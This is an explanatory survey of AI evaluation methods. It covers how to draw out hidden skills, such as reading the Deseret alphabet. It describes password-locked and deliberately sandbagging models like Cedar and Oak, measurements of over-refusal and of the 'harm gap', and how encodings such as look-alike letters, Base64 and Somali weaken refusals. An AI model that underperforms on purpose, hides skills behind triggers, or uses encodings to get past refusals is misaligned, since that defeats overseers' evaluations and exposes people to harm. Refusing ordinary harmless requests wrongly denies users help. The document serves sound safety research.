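Here p₀ is an answer's probability before training, q is its probability afterwards, R is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model gives the same wrong reading half the time and the right one once in 1,000 attempts. The right reading becomes more common than the wrong one once its reward is higher by more than β ln 500, or about 6.2β. The resulting jump in accuracy can look like a new ability, although the model could already produce the right answer. It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and conclude that the model lacks a skill it has, because reinforcement learning fails if no correct reading turns up during training.

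A researcher with access to the model's internals can change its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, by switching off some components or pushing the activations in a chosen direction. If the model starts reading Deseret after the researcher switches off a few components, the skill must already have been in its weights, because switching them off adds no information about the alphabet. But anyone who tries hundreds of components will find some that raise the score by luck. The researcher therefore needs to compare the chosen components with random sets of the same size, using fresh test questions.

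### Telling a revealed skill from a taught one

Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, tried to prompt four openly available models to write their reasoning in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places. The prompts failed, even when they included a table of letters. Fang and Marks then fine-tuned a related model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, on about 85,500 examples with the reasoning converted to ROT13, and it learned to reason in the cipher. On 50 questions that each required identifying a person and then a US state, it got the person right 73.5% of the time and the state right 83.7% of the time.

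ROT13 is common enough online that the model's pretraining data almost certainly included it. Training on 85,500 examples may therefore have drawn out a skill the model nearly had already, but that many examples are also enough to teach a new one. Fang and Marks did not need to determine which had happened, because they were studying whether researchers could recover the hidden reasoning from the model's internals. An evaluator who wants to know what the original model could do would need to determine this.

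According to Li and Liu, training elicits a capability if it makes the model do more often what it could already practically do within a given budget, and creates one if the model could not do it within that budget before. An evaluator can check for this before any training by sampling the original model many times on each item. If the model occasionally transcribes a whole Deseret sentence correctly, that is unlikely to be luck, whereas guessing would often produce correct answers to four-option questions. The result depends on the budget, since a skill that never appears in ten samples may appear in 10,000.

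The amount of training a model needs before it shows a skill is also evidence of whether it already had that skill. According to *Bits That Count* (2026), drawing out an existing skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar standard, and a single example is sometimes enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one.

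Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this idea into a measurement. For n training examples,

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\, \ell_i - L_{\text{test}} \,\right]$$

where ℓᵢ is the model's prediction error on example i just before it trains on that example, and L_test is the finished model's average error on new examples. The sum estimates how much the model learned from the training data that carries over to other cases. If training reveals a skill, the first few examples do most of the work, and the sum divided by n falls steadily as the evaluator adds more. If training teaches a skill with many parts, this average may rise at first, because the model can't do much until it has seen most of the parts.

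The early part of the curve can mislead, because a model may first learn how to lay out an answer, which looks like rapid progress on the skill itself. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the reply that contains the answer. They also describe two controls. If the experimenter assigns the training answers at random, there is nothing general to learn, and the measure should fall to about zero. If the experimenter teaches the model a skill beforehand, later training on a related task should start to look like elicitation. In their experiments, teaching the skill first reduced the information needed by a factor of 10 to 100, which is good evidence that the curves reflect what the model had already learned.

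Another control is to give the same training to a model known to lack the skill. If it improves just as fast, the training was probably enough to teach the skill, and the original model's improvement is little evidence that it already had it. A suitable model is hard to find, because one that has never seen Deseret may also be smaller or worse at English, and may learn more slowly for that reason alone.

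### A worked example with the Deseret alphabet

An alphabet is a difficult case for these methods because there is so little to learn. A complete matching of 40 symbols to 40 sounds contains at most log₂(40!) bits, or about 159, and one long sentence with its reading could reveal half the letters. Learning an alphabet quickly is therefore weaker evidence that a model already had the skill than learning organic chemistry quickly would be.

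The evaluator starts by writing 200 test sentences about everyday things. They need to be new because the Book of Mormon was printed in Deseret, and the model might recite passages it remembers. A program converts the sentences to Deseret using a pronunciation dictionary, and the scoring accepts words that sound alike, such as "pear" and "pair". If the model gets none of the 200 right, the 95% upper limit on its true success rate is about 1.5%. The evaluator then names the script, asks for a transcript, and allows more reasoning, recording the score at each step.

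If the score stays at zero, the evaluator fine-tunes the model, using a shuffled version of Deseret as a control so that no second model is needed. Shuffled Deseret has the same letters but assigns them to sounds at random, so it cannot have appeared in the model's pretraining data. The evaluator trains one copy of the model on real Deseret and another on shuffled Deseret, with the same sentences and settings, and repeats this with different numbers of demonstrations. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

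| Demonstrations | Real Deseret | Shuffled Deseret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 48% | 0% |
| 4 | 66% | 3% |
| 16 | 71% | 19% |
| 64 | 74% | 52% |
| 256 | 76% | 70% |

These results would show that the model already knew a good deal of Deseret. After training on one demonstration, it gets nearly half the sentences right, up from none, while the same amount of training on the shuffled alphabet produces no improvement. An evaluator who ran only the largest experiment would have missed this, because 256 demonstrations are enough to teach either version. If the scores in both columns had risen together, the better explanation would have been that the training taught the model the skill.

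This control can exaggerate the difference, because a model that knows real Deseret may find the shuffled version confusing. The evaluator can check for prior knowledge by leaving half a dozen letters out of every demonstration and then testing single words that depend on them. If the letters for "b" and "h" are left out, a model that can still tell "bat" from "hat" must have learned them somewhere else. Single words work better than sentences because a model can often guess a word from the rest of its sentence.

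Once the evaluator has good evidence that the model can read Deseret, the format belongs on the list for refusal testing. If the model fails on the missing letters and learns both alphabets at the same rate, it probably lacked the skill, and Deseret can have low priority for that model.

### Password-locked models

Elicitation methods are hard to judge on naturally hidden skills, because when a method fails, nobody knows whether the model had the skill. In 2024 Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding skills themselves. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password. Most of the models had about 7 billion parameters and are now out of date, but later researchers have reused the design.

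The main experiments covered four tasks: writing code (3,837 problems), mathematics (12,500), explaining mistakes in code (3,726) and MMLU questions (15,439). For the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, but MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a whole worked solution gives the model more information than the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password.

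The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the researchers used answers from Llama 7B as demonstrations, many of them wrong, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed well below the performance the password would have unlocked. More demonstrations of the same quality did not raise them to that level.

Reinforcement learning was less dependable. In one version, the model went through 50 rounds of generating 640 solutions and training on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and in explaining mistakes. It worked poorly in mathematics because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which rarely solved the problems, so there were few correct solutions to reward.

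The researchers also built locks that depended on the layout of the question and answer instead of a password. Fine-tuning opened these about as easily as the password locks, which is encouraging for anyone studying formats. But demonstrations from a subject outside the data used for locking were not very effective, so training a model on one rare script may not bring out what it knows of another.

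### Harder locks and an auditing game

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues built ordinary password-locked models and "circuit-broken" ones, whose hidden skills were meant to be harder to draw out. The circuit-broken models had extra training that changes their internal representations as well as their words when the password is missing. Niyigaba and colleagues later tested several elicitation methods on these models and found that the best method depended on the type of lock. For the password-locked version of one Mistral model, five solved examples in the prompt gave 57.8% accuracy and full fine-tuning gave 28.2%. For the circuit-broken version, the solved examples gave 26.8% and fine-tuning gave 58.4%. An evaluator who assumed that fine-tuning was the stronger method because it takes more computation would have badly underestimated the password-locked version.

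In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked whether an auditor could tell a sandbagging model from an honest one. A red team prepared five models for a blue team to classify. Two of them sandbagged. Cedar, a version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, imitated an 8-billion-parameter model across a broad range of tasks. Oak underperformed only on computer-security exercises. Its password was a two-space indent in the descriptions of its tools, and it did badly when they had the usual four spaces. The other three models were honest, but the red team gave two of them distracting habits, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning.

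In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It classified one of the five correctly. It suspected all three honest models and judged only Cedar, a sandbagger, fit to deploy. Most of its mistakes came from relying on prompts. The team tried a wide range of them, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses, and expected large improvements only from sandbaggers. But honest models improved too, some of them more than Cedar.

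In the second phase the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. Training Cedar on a single correct demonstration raised its scores above those the password unlocked, and the team caught Cedar. The team still judged only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time to train Oak on a security exercise. Analysis after the game showed that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

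Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, so the demonstration did more than remove the lock. Fine-tuning also improved some honest models, one of them by 10 points on hard science questions. The clearest case of teaching was tic-tac-toe, where a single example raised most models' scores to nearly 100%. The opponent always replied the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration. The blue team also kept whichever stage of training gave the highest test score, which makes every improvement look somewhat larger.

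Other kinds of training helped less. Demonstrations from one task improved Cedar on most others but did not improve Oak on the security exercises. Training models to stop refusing harmful requests had brought out hidden performance in some earlier work, including *The Elicitation Game*, but it did not here, possibly because the earlier training data were closer to the tests.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. This is fairly good news for someone evaluating formats, who mainly needs to know whether a skill can be drawn out. A model that reads Deseret after one example needs the same refusal tests whether or not it had been hiding the skill.

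### Switching off attention heads

Niyigaba and colleagues looked for signs of sandbagging in attention heads, the individual units of a model's attention mechanism. They gave four open models 400 MMLU questions under two prompts, one asking for correct answers and one giving the model an incentive to fail. For each pair of heads, they measured how closely the outputs varied together across the questions. They kept the strongest 25% of these links and sorted the heads into closely linked groups.

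The heads had fewer links within their own groups when the models underperformed, in all four models and with all four ways of forming the groups. Rewording the honest prompt changed the links much less, so different wording alone does not explain the effect.

The researchers then switched off the heads that had lost the most links. Under the prompt to fail, Mistral-24B's score rose from 24% to 53%, and Qwen3-32B's from 27% to 65%. Switching off the same number of random heads left both scores roughly unchanged. Across all the models, accuracy under the honest prompt fell by at most 1.25 percentage points. This is strong evidence that the intervention uncovered knowledge the models already had. For Qwen3-32B, however, including five solved examples in the prompt worked better, with a score of 73%.

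The team also trained small adjustments to the selected heads. With four demonstrations, this brought Mistral-24B to 71%, compared with 68% for full fine-tuning, and the results varied less from run to run. But with sixteen demonstrations, full fine-tuning did slightly better on Qwen3-32B (74% against 71%).

Some of the models showed signs of the hidden skill before any intervention. When prompted to fail, Llama-3.3-70B answered only 6.5% of questions correctly on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where guessing among four options would score about 25%. A model has to recognise the right answers to avoid them so consistently. This clue disappears when a sandbagging model imitates a weaker one, as Cedar did.

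Niyigaba and colleagues do not claim that the lost links cause the underperformance. Their method also needs a condition in which the model succeeds. For the password-locked models, they created one by writing the first few words of the reply, which already recovered part of the hidden skill. An evaluator whose model has never read a word of Deseret has no such condition. The method therefore seems better suited to building on a partial success than to finding a skill that has never appeared.

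### Whether locked models are too easy to unlock

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers hid the skill on purpose. Naturally hidden skills might be harder to draw out, as Greenblatt and colleagues themselves point out. A password lock can follow a simple rule, whereas a natural failure may depend on the context in complicated ways. Their models had also practised the good answers during fine-tuning, which may have made those answers easier to draw out. And a model that imitates weak answers still attempts the task, so reinforcement learning has attempts to reward.

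To address part of this, they trained small models with the lock in place from the start. The task was to apply a series of simple functions to a list of numbers, and without the password the models skipped half of the functions. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that had acquired the lock later, but still only a small number of demonstrations. This makes it less likely that the main results depended on a shallow lock. The experiment provides little evidence about skills picked up incidentally in pretraining, because the models had only 18 million parameters and practised a single artificial task.

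Taylor and colleagues have no full answer either. They advise caution about their successes with fine-tuning, because a model that sandbags to pursue its own goals might adapt to resist elicitation.

An unexercised skill may be easier or harder to draw out than a password-locked one. Nobody trained the model to hide its knowledge of Deseret, so naming the script may be enough. But the model may have seen Deseret only a handful of times and never practised reading it aloud in English, so one demonstration could easily fail where it would have unlocked a password-locked model. If a few demonstrations produce nothing, the evaluator should keep adding more, alongside the shuffled alphabet, before concluding that the model lacks the skill.

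## Testing whether refusal still tracks harm in an unusual format

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 100 harmful requests in the Deseret alphabet and the model refuses 99 of them. The model may have read the requests and recognised the harm in them. It may refuse anything in Deseret, including a request for a soup recipe. Or it may have misread the requests and given confused replies that the evaluator counted as refusals. The refusal rate is 99% in all three cases, but safety training works as intended only in the first.

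### The harm gap

To separate the first two cases, the evaluator also sends harmless requests in the same format. The harm gap is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on matched harmless ones:

$$\Delta = r_{\text{harmful}} - r_{\text{harmless}}$$

The gap between the refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests is 1 for a model that refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one, and 0 for a model that refuses both equally often, including one that refuses everything or nothing. The harmful and harmless requests need to cover the same topics. Otherwise a model that refused anything about chemistry could score well because only the harmful requests mentioned it.

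A model that helps with most harmful requests can have the same gap as one that refuses most harmless requests, so an evaluator should report both refusal rates along with the gap. For example, the gap is 0.4 for a model that refuses 40% of harmful requests and no harmless ones, and also for a model that refuses all harmful requests and 60% of harmless ones.

Few studies of disguised requests include this control. Wei and colleagues asked only one harmless question in each format. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed eleven papers on disguised requests and found only one that reported how often models wrongly rejected disguised harmless requests. That rate reached 40% for one model and cipher.

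### Four models under one encoding

Zhang and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and 100 harmless requests on matching themes, such as a harmful and a harmless request about defamation. They encoded the requests by replacing some Latin letters with Cyrillic letters that look the same (homoglyphs), and told the model in instructions around the request that the text was encoded.

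| Model | Plain: harmful refused | Plain: harmless refused | Plain: Δ | Encoded: harmful refused | Encoded: harmless refused | Encoded: Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 0.82 | 99% | 99% | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 0.81 | 91% | 30% | 0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 0.79 | 93% | 48% | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 0.37 | 91% | 63% | 0.28 |

Llama refused harmless encoded requests just as often as harmful ones. Someone who tested only harmful requests would miss this and conclude that all four models handle the encoding well and that Llama handles it best. Moving from plain text to the encoding raised Mistral's refusals from 38% to 91% on harmful requests and from 1% to 63% on harmless ones. The first increase alone would make Mistral seem much safer under the encoding.

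On encoded harmful requests, the highest and lowest refusal rates are only 8 points apart. In simulations of four identical models, chance alone typically produced a spread of about 4 points, so the real differences are small. On encoded harmless requests, the spread is 69 points, compared with the 8 that chance would typically produce.

How precise is a gap measured this way? With 100 independent requests of each kind, the standard error for Qwen's encoded gap is

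$$\sqrt{\frac{0.91 \times 0.09}{100} + \frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{100}} \approx 0.054$$

and the 95% interval is 1.96 times that on either side, or about 0.61 ± 0.11. The lower end, 0.50, is still far above Llama's zero. Finer comparisons are harder. The difference between Qwen and Tülu is 0.16, with an interval of about ±0.15 if the samples are independent, so the test only just separates them. Narrowing Qwen's interval to ±0.05 would take about 450 requests of each kind.

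The interval accounts only for chance variation in which requests were chosen. Qwen's gap was 0.59 and 0.55 in two other runs on the same requests, even though the researchers had turned off random sampling. They attribute such changes to small rounding differences that depend on which requests the computer processes together.

### Separating the instructions from the encoding

An encoded request usually comes with instructions, and a model may react to those instead of the encoding. To check, Zhang and colleagues added a scaffold condition, which keeps the instructions but leaves the request in plain text. The results come from a separate run, so some figures differ slightly from those above.

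| Model | Harmless refused: plain | Harmless refused: scaffold | Harmless refused: encoded | Δ plain | Δ scaffold | Δ encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 83% | 99% | 0.83 | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11% | 12% | 33% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 16% | 46% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 1% | 12% | 64% | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

The instructions alone removed most of Llama's gap, raising its refusals of harmless requests from 10% to 83%. Tülu's gap also shrank mainly because of the instructions. Qwen barely reacted to them, and nearly all of the reduction in its gap came from changing the letters of the request. If the study had compared only plain and encoded requests, the encoding would have seemed responsible in every case.

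The scaffold condition is an imperfect control because it tells the model that a plain request is encoded, and a model might refuse partly because this announcement is false. The design also has no condition with encoded letters but without the announcement, so it can't show how Llama would respond to look-alike letters that a user unknowingly pasted from a web page.

Irrelevant features of a request can affect larger commercial models too. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank image to otherwise unchanged text requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate on harmless questions about sensitive topics rose from 12% to 63%, while its rate on ordinary requests stayed at 2%. GPT-4o mini's refusal rate on the sensitive questions rose from 12% to 46%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. Telling the three affected models to ignore the image removed only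 6 to 12 points of the increase. An evaluator who sends encoded requests as images would therefore also need a blank-image control.

### How the gap changed during training

The four models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show what training does to the gap. Tülu 3 is more useful because its developers released a version after each of three training stages: first training on demonstrations, then training towards preferred replies, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Zhang and colleagues ran the look-alike test on all three versions.

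| | Demonstrations | Preferences | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ plain | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Encoded: harmful refused | 99% | 90% | 94% |
| Encoded: harmless refused | 79% | 61% | 48% |
| Δ encoded | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

Between the first stage and the last, refusals of encoded harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The encoded gap still rose by 0.26 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.38), because the model refused fewer harmless requests. A test with only harmful requests would have missed this improvement.

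The researchers stress that training did not bring the encoded gap closer to the plain one, since the difference between them was 0.35 after the first stage and 0.34 after the last. But that conclusion depends on subtracting one gap from the other. As a share of the plain gap, the encoded gap rose from 36% to 58%. Tülu's developers had added harmless training requests specifically to reduce over-refusal in ordinary text, and much of the benefit seems to have carried over to the encoding.

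### A second encoding

Zhang and colleagues also tried Unicode's bold mathematical letters. Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, a gap of 0.18 instead of zero. Qwen's gap was 0.77, almost as large as in plain text. Llama's complete failure to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones therefore depended on the encoding as well as the model.

Tülu's results show that the gap alone can mislead. In the run that compared the two encodings, its gap was similar for look-alike letters (0.42) and bold letters (0.38), but it refused 93% of harmful requests with look-alike letters and only 44% with bold ones. The harmful refusal rate is therefore the most important number for Tülu with bold letters, although the researchers argue that refusals of harmful requests reveal little about a model under encoding. Their argument holds for look-alike letters, where every model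 refused nearly all harmful requests.

Mistral refused every request in bold letters, harmful or harmless. It could not decode any of them, so the gap of zero between its two refusal rates does not show whether it can recognise harm in that format.

### Checking that the model can read the request

Mistral's result was easy to interpret because the researchers had measured its decoding ability. Without that check, a model's failure to read a request can look like safe behaviour. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) found this problem with five open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. Maddula wrote 300 harmful requests, each in plain text and six altered forms, then sorted the 10,500 replies into harmful help, safe responses, comprehension failures, and replies too unclear to classify.

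In Base64, the models gave harmful help in only 2 of 1,500 replies (0.13%), compared with 22.87% in plain text. But safe responses also fell, from 77% to 33%, and 65.6% of the replies were comprehension failures. In the 343 cases where a model had given harmful help in plain text, sending the same model the same request in Base64 produced 299 comprehension failures and only 34 safe responses.

Many of these failures were easy to miss because the models often wrote that they had decoded the request, then answered a harmless one they had made up. Mistral 7B responded to harmful requests with a recipe for tomato sauce, instructions for folding a paper aeroplane, and the opening lines of *Hamlet*. Gemma 3 4B planned a pineapple-themed birthday party. An evaluator who counted only harmful answers would score all of these responses as safe, but a later model that read Base64 correctly might answer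 the real requests.

The exact figures are less certain. A human checked 29 responses labelled as comprehension failures in Base64 and two other hard forms, and agreed with 19 of the labels, but judged six to be safe responses and two to be harmful help. If even 1% of the Base64 comprehension failures were harmful help, that would add about ten cases to the two that Maddula counted. Maddula also ran compressed versions of the models, and the compression may have made them worse at reading. Maddula sent no harmless requests, so the results can't show a harm gap.

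Even a clear refusal doesn't prove that the model understood the request. Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, gave nine models harmful spoken requests along with video from the user's point of view. They separately asked each model what the user wanted to do and who might be harmed. VITA-1.5 refused 26% of the requests and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused 23%, but VITA had understood only about a sixth of the requests it refused, and Qwen about three fifths. Across all the models, the refusal rate was 50.2% for requests they understood and 24.4% for the rest. These figures are only a rough guide to why a model refused, because answering a separate question may draw on abilities it did not use when refusing.

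For this reason, *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) recommends checking comprehension before safety. A similar problem appears across languages, where *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports less harmful output and more failed answers, but no increase in refusals.

The reading check should use harmless text, because safety training can lower a model's decoding score on harmful text. In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) asked five models to decode messages without acting on them. Across four simpler ciphers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on average recovered 71% of harmless texts exactly but only 46% of harmful instructions, while GPT-4o recovered 48% and 42%.

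The type of error helps to explain the drop. On the Caesar cipher, Claude's exact matches fell from 99% for harmless texts to 64% for harmful instructions, and its average similarity score fell from 1.00 to 0.70. This is about what one would expect if Claude had declined a third of the tasks outright. On Atbash, exact matches fell from 90% to 58% but similarity only from 0.99 to 0.92, so many of those failures were probably small mistakes. The harmless texts also differed from the harmful instructions in topic and style, which could account for some of the drop.

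A model might refuse harmless requests more often simply because it reads them less well, so having it decode both harmful and harmless requests is still a useful check on the harm gap. Zhang and colleagues ran this check only after a reader asked about it. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and encoding, decoding ability differed by no more than two percentage points between the two kinds of request, so poor reading of the harmless requests does not explain their results.

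### Errors in labelling the replies

Tests like these produce thousands of replies, and researchers usually have another language model label them. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to label refusals, with instructions to count irrelevant replies and replies that only repeated the request as refusals. As a check, they gave it the encoded text alone in place of a reply, and it labeled all 1,500 cases as refusals.

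Much of what the study calls refusal is a failure to engage with the request. When two other AI models relabelled a sample of replies, they classed 63% and 49% of the judge's refusals as repetition or irrelevance. The researchers recalculated each gap without the replies that repeated the request and discarded results that changed too much. This check did not exclude irrelevant replies, such as a recipe for tomato sauce. With look-alike letters, Llama's gap changed by only 0.002. In the tests of Tülu's training stages, however, the check ruled out four of nine results, all from two other encodings.

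The study lists twelve faults in its own methods. Besides the missing controls, they include a decoding score so strict that it marked 328 nearly perfect readings as failures, and software that recorded unmeasured results as negative. Six of the twelve made models look safer than they were. Zhang and colleagues think this is no accident, because a broken test usually produces no harmful answers and nobody looks for the fault. Similarly, in Maddula's study, GPT-OSS 20B returned empty replies to all 300 Base64 requests. Maddula traced these to the generation settings and left the model out of the main results.

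Labelling errors can also be in the opposite direction. A second judge, meant to detect successful attacks, flagged 61% to 70% of replies to plain harmless requests, which contained no attack. In effect, it flagged any reply that was not a refusal. Zhang and colleagues therefore report no attack success rates.

Labels are least reliable for replies that neither refuse nor help. In *SpeechJBB* (2026), a test with spoken requests, an AI judge and two human annotators sorted replies into refusals, harmful answers and deflections (off-topic replies). They disagreed in 54 of 360 comparisons, and 52 of those involved deflections. An evaluator testing an unusual format should expect many deflections and label them separately.

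The effect of labelling errors on the harm gap is easy to work out if the judge makes them equally often on both kinds of request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for attack success rates that works for refusals too. If the judge detects a share t of real refusals and wrongly labels a share f of other replies as refusals, then

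$$r_{\text{measured}} = t\,r + f\,(1 - r) = f + (t - f)\,r$$

Subtracting the harmless rate from the harmful one cancels the first f, leaving a measured gap of (t − f)Δ. With t at 95% and f at 5%, a true gap of 0.61 would be measured as 0.55. But if the judge is less accurate on one kind of request, the errors no longer cancel and could create a gap where none exists.

### When attack success rates are comparable

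Most red-teaming studies report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack produced a harmful answer. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each study measures it accurately. They found that published comparisons often fail to meet one of these conditions.

One common problem is that studies allow different numbers of attempts. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

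$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts will succeed at least once 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues use 392 because one well-known study compared the best of 392 replies under its own method with a single reply under a rival's. They also took 160 undisguised requests from another study and sent each one 50 times to Llama 2 7B, an old model, with randomness set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was judged harmful. That study had reported 31% from single replies, though it used a different judge. An evaluator who allows many attempts at an encoded request must therefore allow as many at the plain one, or the effect of repetition may be mistaken for an effect of the encoding.

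A 99% refusal rate can also lead to different results when requests are repeated. If every harmful request has a 1% chance of being answered on each try, only about 61% of them will still be unanswered after 50 tries. If the model always answers 1% of the requests and always refuses the rest, repetition changes nothing. Evaluators have to send each request several times to tell these cases apart. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that using a single reply to classify each request as refused or answered gave the wrong result for 7.6% of requests. It recommends at least three replies per request, or ten or more for decisions about releasing a model.

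The choice of judge can also change the result. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models under one attack. The success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. By human labels, the two models were about equally vulnerable (4.2% and 5.0%). One judge rated the older model as more vulnerable and another the newer one, partly because the second judge had flagged refusals that mentioned weapons. The human labels came from one annotator, so they are a reference point more than a correct answer. The paper also reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, of which only five had developed their own definition of harmfulness and 23 gave none.

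Some supposedly harmful requests are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier study had written to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities, and judged that only one clearly did. If a fifth of the "harmful" requests are harmless, a model with perfect judgement would have a harm gap of 0.8 instead of 1.

The test still needs the harmless requests, even with a careful comparison with plain text. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open models with the same harmful requests before and after applying eleven known attacks. Unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65% on average, but three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may be robust, may have failed to interpret the altered requests, or may have reacted to the attack's appearance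 rather than its content. Judging errors could also explain the drop. They recommend reading safety scores together with capability scores, because "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe".

### Whether a model should refuse a whole format

A developer might be satisfied with Llama refusing 99% of both harmful and harmless requests in this format. Few people have a good reason to disguise a request with look-alike letters, and those who do can usually retype it. A model that can read only part of a request is also likely to misjudge whether it is harmful. Zhang and colleagues claim only that a test should distinguish a model that refuses everything in such a format from one that recognises harm. They take no position on whether refusing everything is right.

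The case against blanket refusal is stronger for formats with ordinary uses. Maddula points out that programmers routinely paste Base64 into models, and that text copied from websites can contain look-alike letters. A user who didn't notice those letters wouldn't know why the model had refused. Maskey and colleagues go further and regard refusing to decode a harmful message as over-refusal, because decoding a message is different from doing what it asks. That seems right for a moderator who needs to know what a message says, but less so if the decoded text would itself be dangerous.

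The trade-off depends heavily on who uses the format. For their blank-image experiment, Zhang, Feng and colleagues worked out how much worse a harmful answer must be than a wrongful refusal before extra caution is worthwhile:

$$k^{*} = \frac{1 - \pi}{\pi} \cdot \frac{a}{b}$$

Here π is the share of requests that are harmful, a is the increase in refusals of harmless requests, and b is the decrease in harmful answers. As a rough example, Llama's refusal rate on requests written in look-alike letters was 69 percentage points higher than Qwen's for harmless requests and 8 points higher for harmful ones. If every harmful request that a model did not refuse counts as a harmful answer, a/b is about 8.6.

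If 95% of the people who send such text have harmful aims, k* is about 0.45, and blanket refusal is worthwhile even if a harmful answer is only half as bad as a wrongful refusal. If only 10% do, a harmful answer would have to be about 78 times as bad as a wrongful refusal to justify blanket refusal. That may well be true of help with a weapon, but probably not of a fake product review. Neither study measured what share of real requests of this kind are harmful, and without that figure a developer can't tell whether blanket refusal is worthwhile for a given format.

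Blanket refusal also protects a model only in formats that trigger it. Maskey and colleagues put a filter that rejects unusual-looking text in front of GPT-4o. The share of harmless Caesar-cipher messages that the model decoded fell from 90% to 10%, but the filter had no such effect on Morse code. Llama refused 99% of harmful requests written in look-alike letters but only 59% of those in bold letters, so an evaluator who had tested only look-alike letters would have badly overestimated the model's safety with bold ones.

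## Where refusal weakens: languages, layouts, tool calls and robots

Few people write to a chatbot in look-alike letters, but 15 to 20 million people speak Somali as their first language. A developer can't reasonably have a model refuse everything in Somali, so the model needs to refuse requests based on harm, as it does in English. Yet the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training is rarely done outside English, and then only in a handful of widely used languages. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

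### Somali

*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) tested four open models from 2024, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 100 harmful requests in both English and Somali. The English requests came from two public test sets, and Dahir, a native speaker, checked the Somali translations. Each model replied once to each request, with a standing instruction in English to be helpful, harmless and honest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled most of the replies as refused, answered or unclear. An unclear reply was empty, off topic, incoherent or in the wrong language. Dahir later added 50 harmless Somali requests as a control and labelled those replies by hand.

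| Model | English: refused | English: answered | Somali: refused | Somali: answered | Somali: unclear | Harmless Somali: helpful | Harmless Somali: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 0% | 7% | 12% | 81% | 2% | 0% |
| Aya-23-8B | 83% | 17% | 5% | 4% | 91% | 2% | 34% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% | 4% | 25% | 4% | 71% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 0% | 60% | 10% | 30% | 32% | 4% |

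Dahir's main result is the English refusal rate minus the Somali one, not the harm gap. It ranges from 0.40 for Gemma to 0.93 for Llama, and chance can't explain differences that large.

The meaning of these differences is less obvious, because a model that writes poor Somali can look safe or unsafe depending on what the evaluator counts. Llama gave harmful answers to 12% of the Somali requests and refused 7%, and most of its replies were unusable text. It would score 88% on safety if the evaluator counted only harmful answers as failures, but 7% if only refusals counted as safe.

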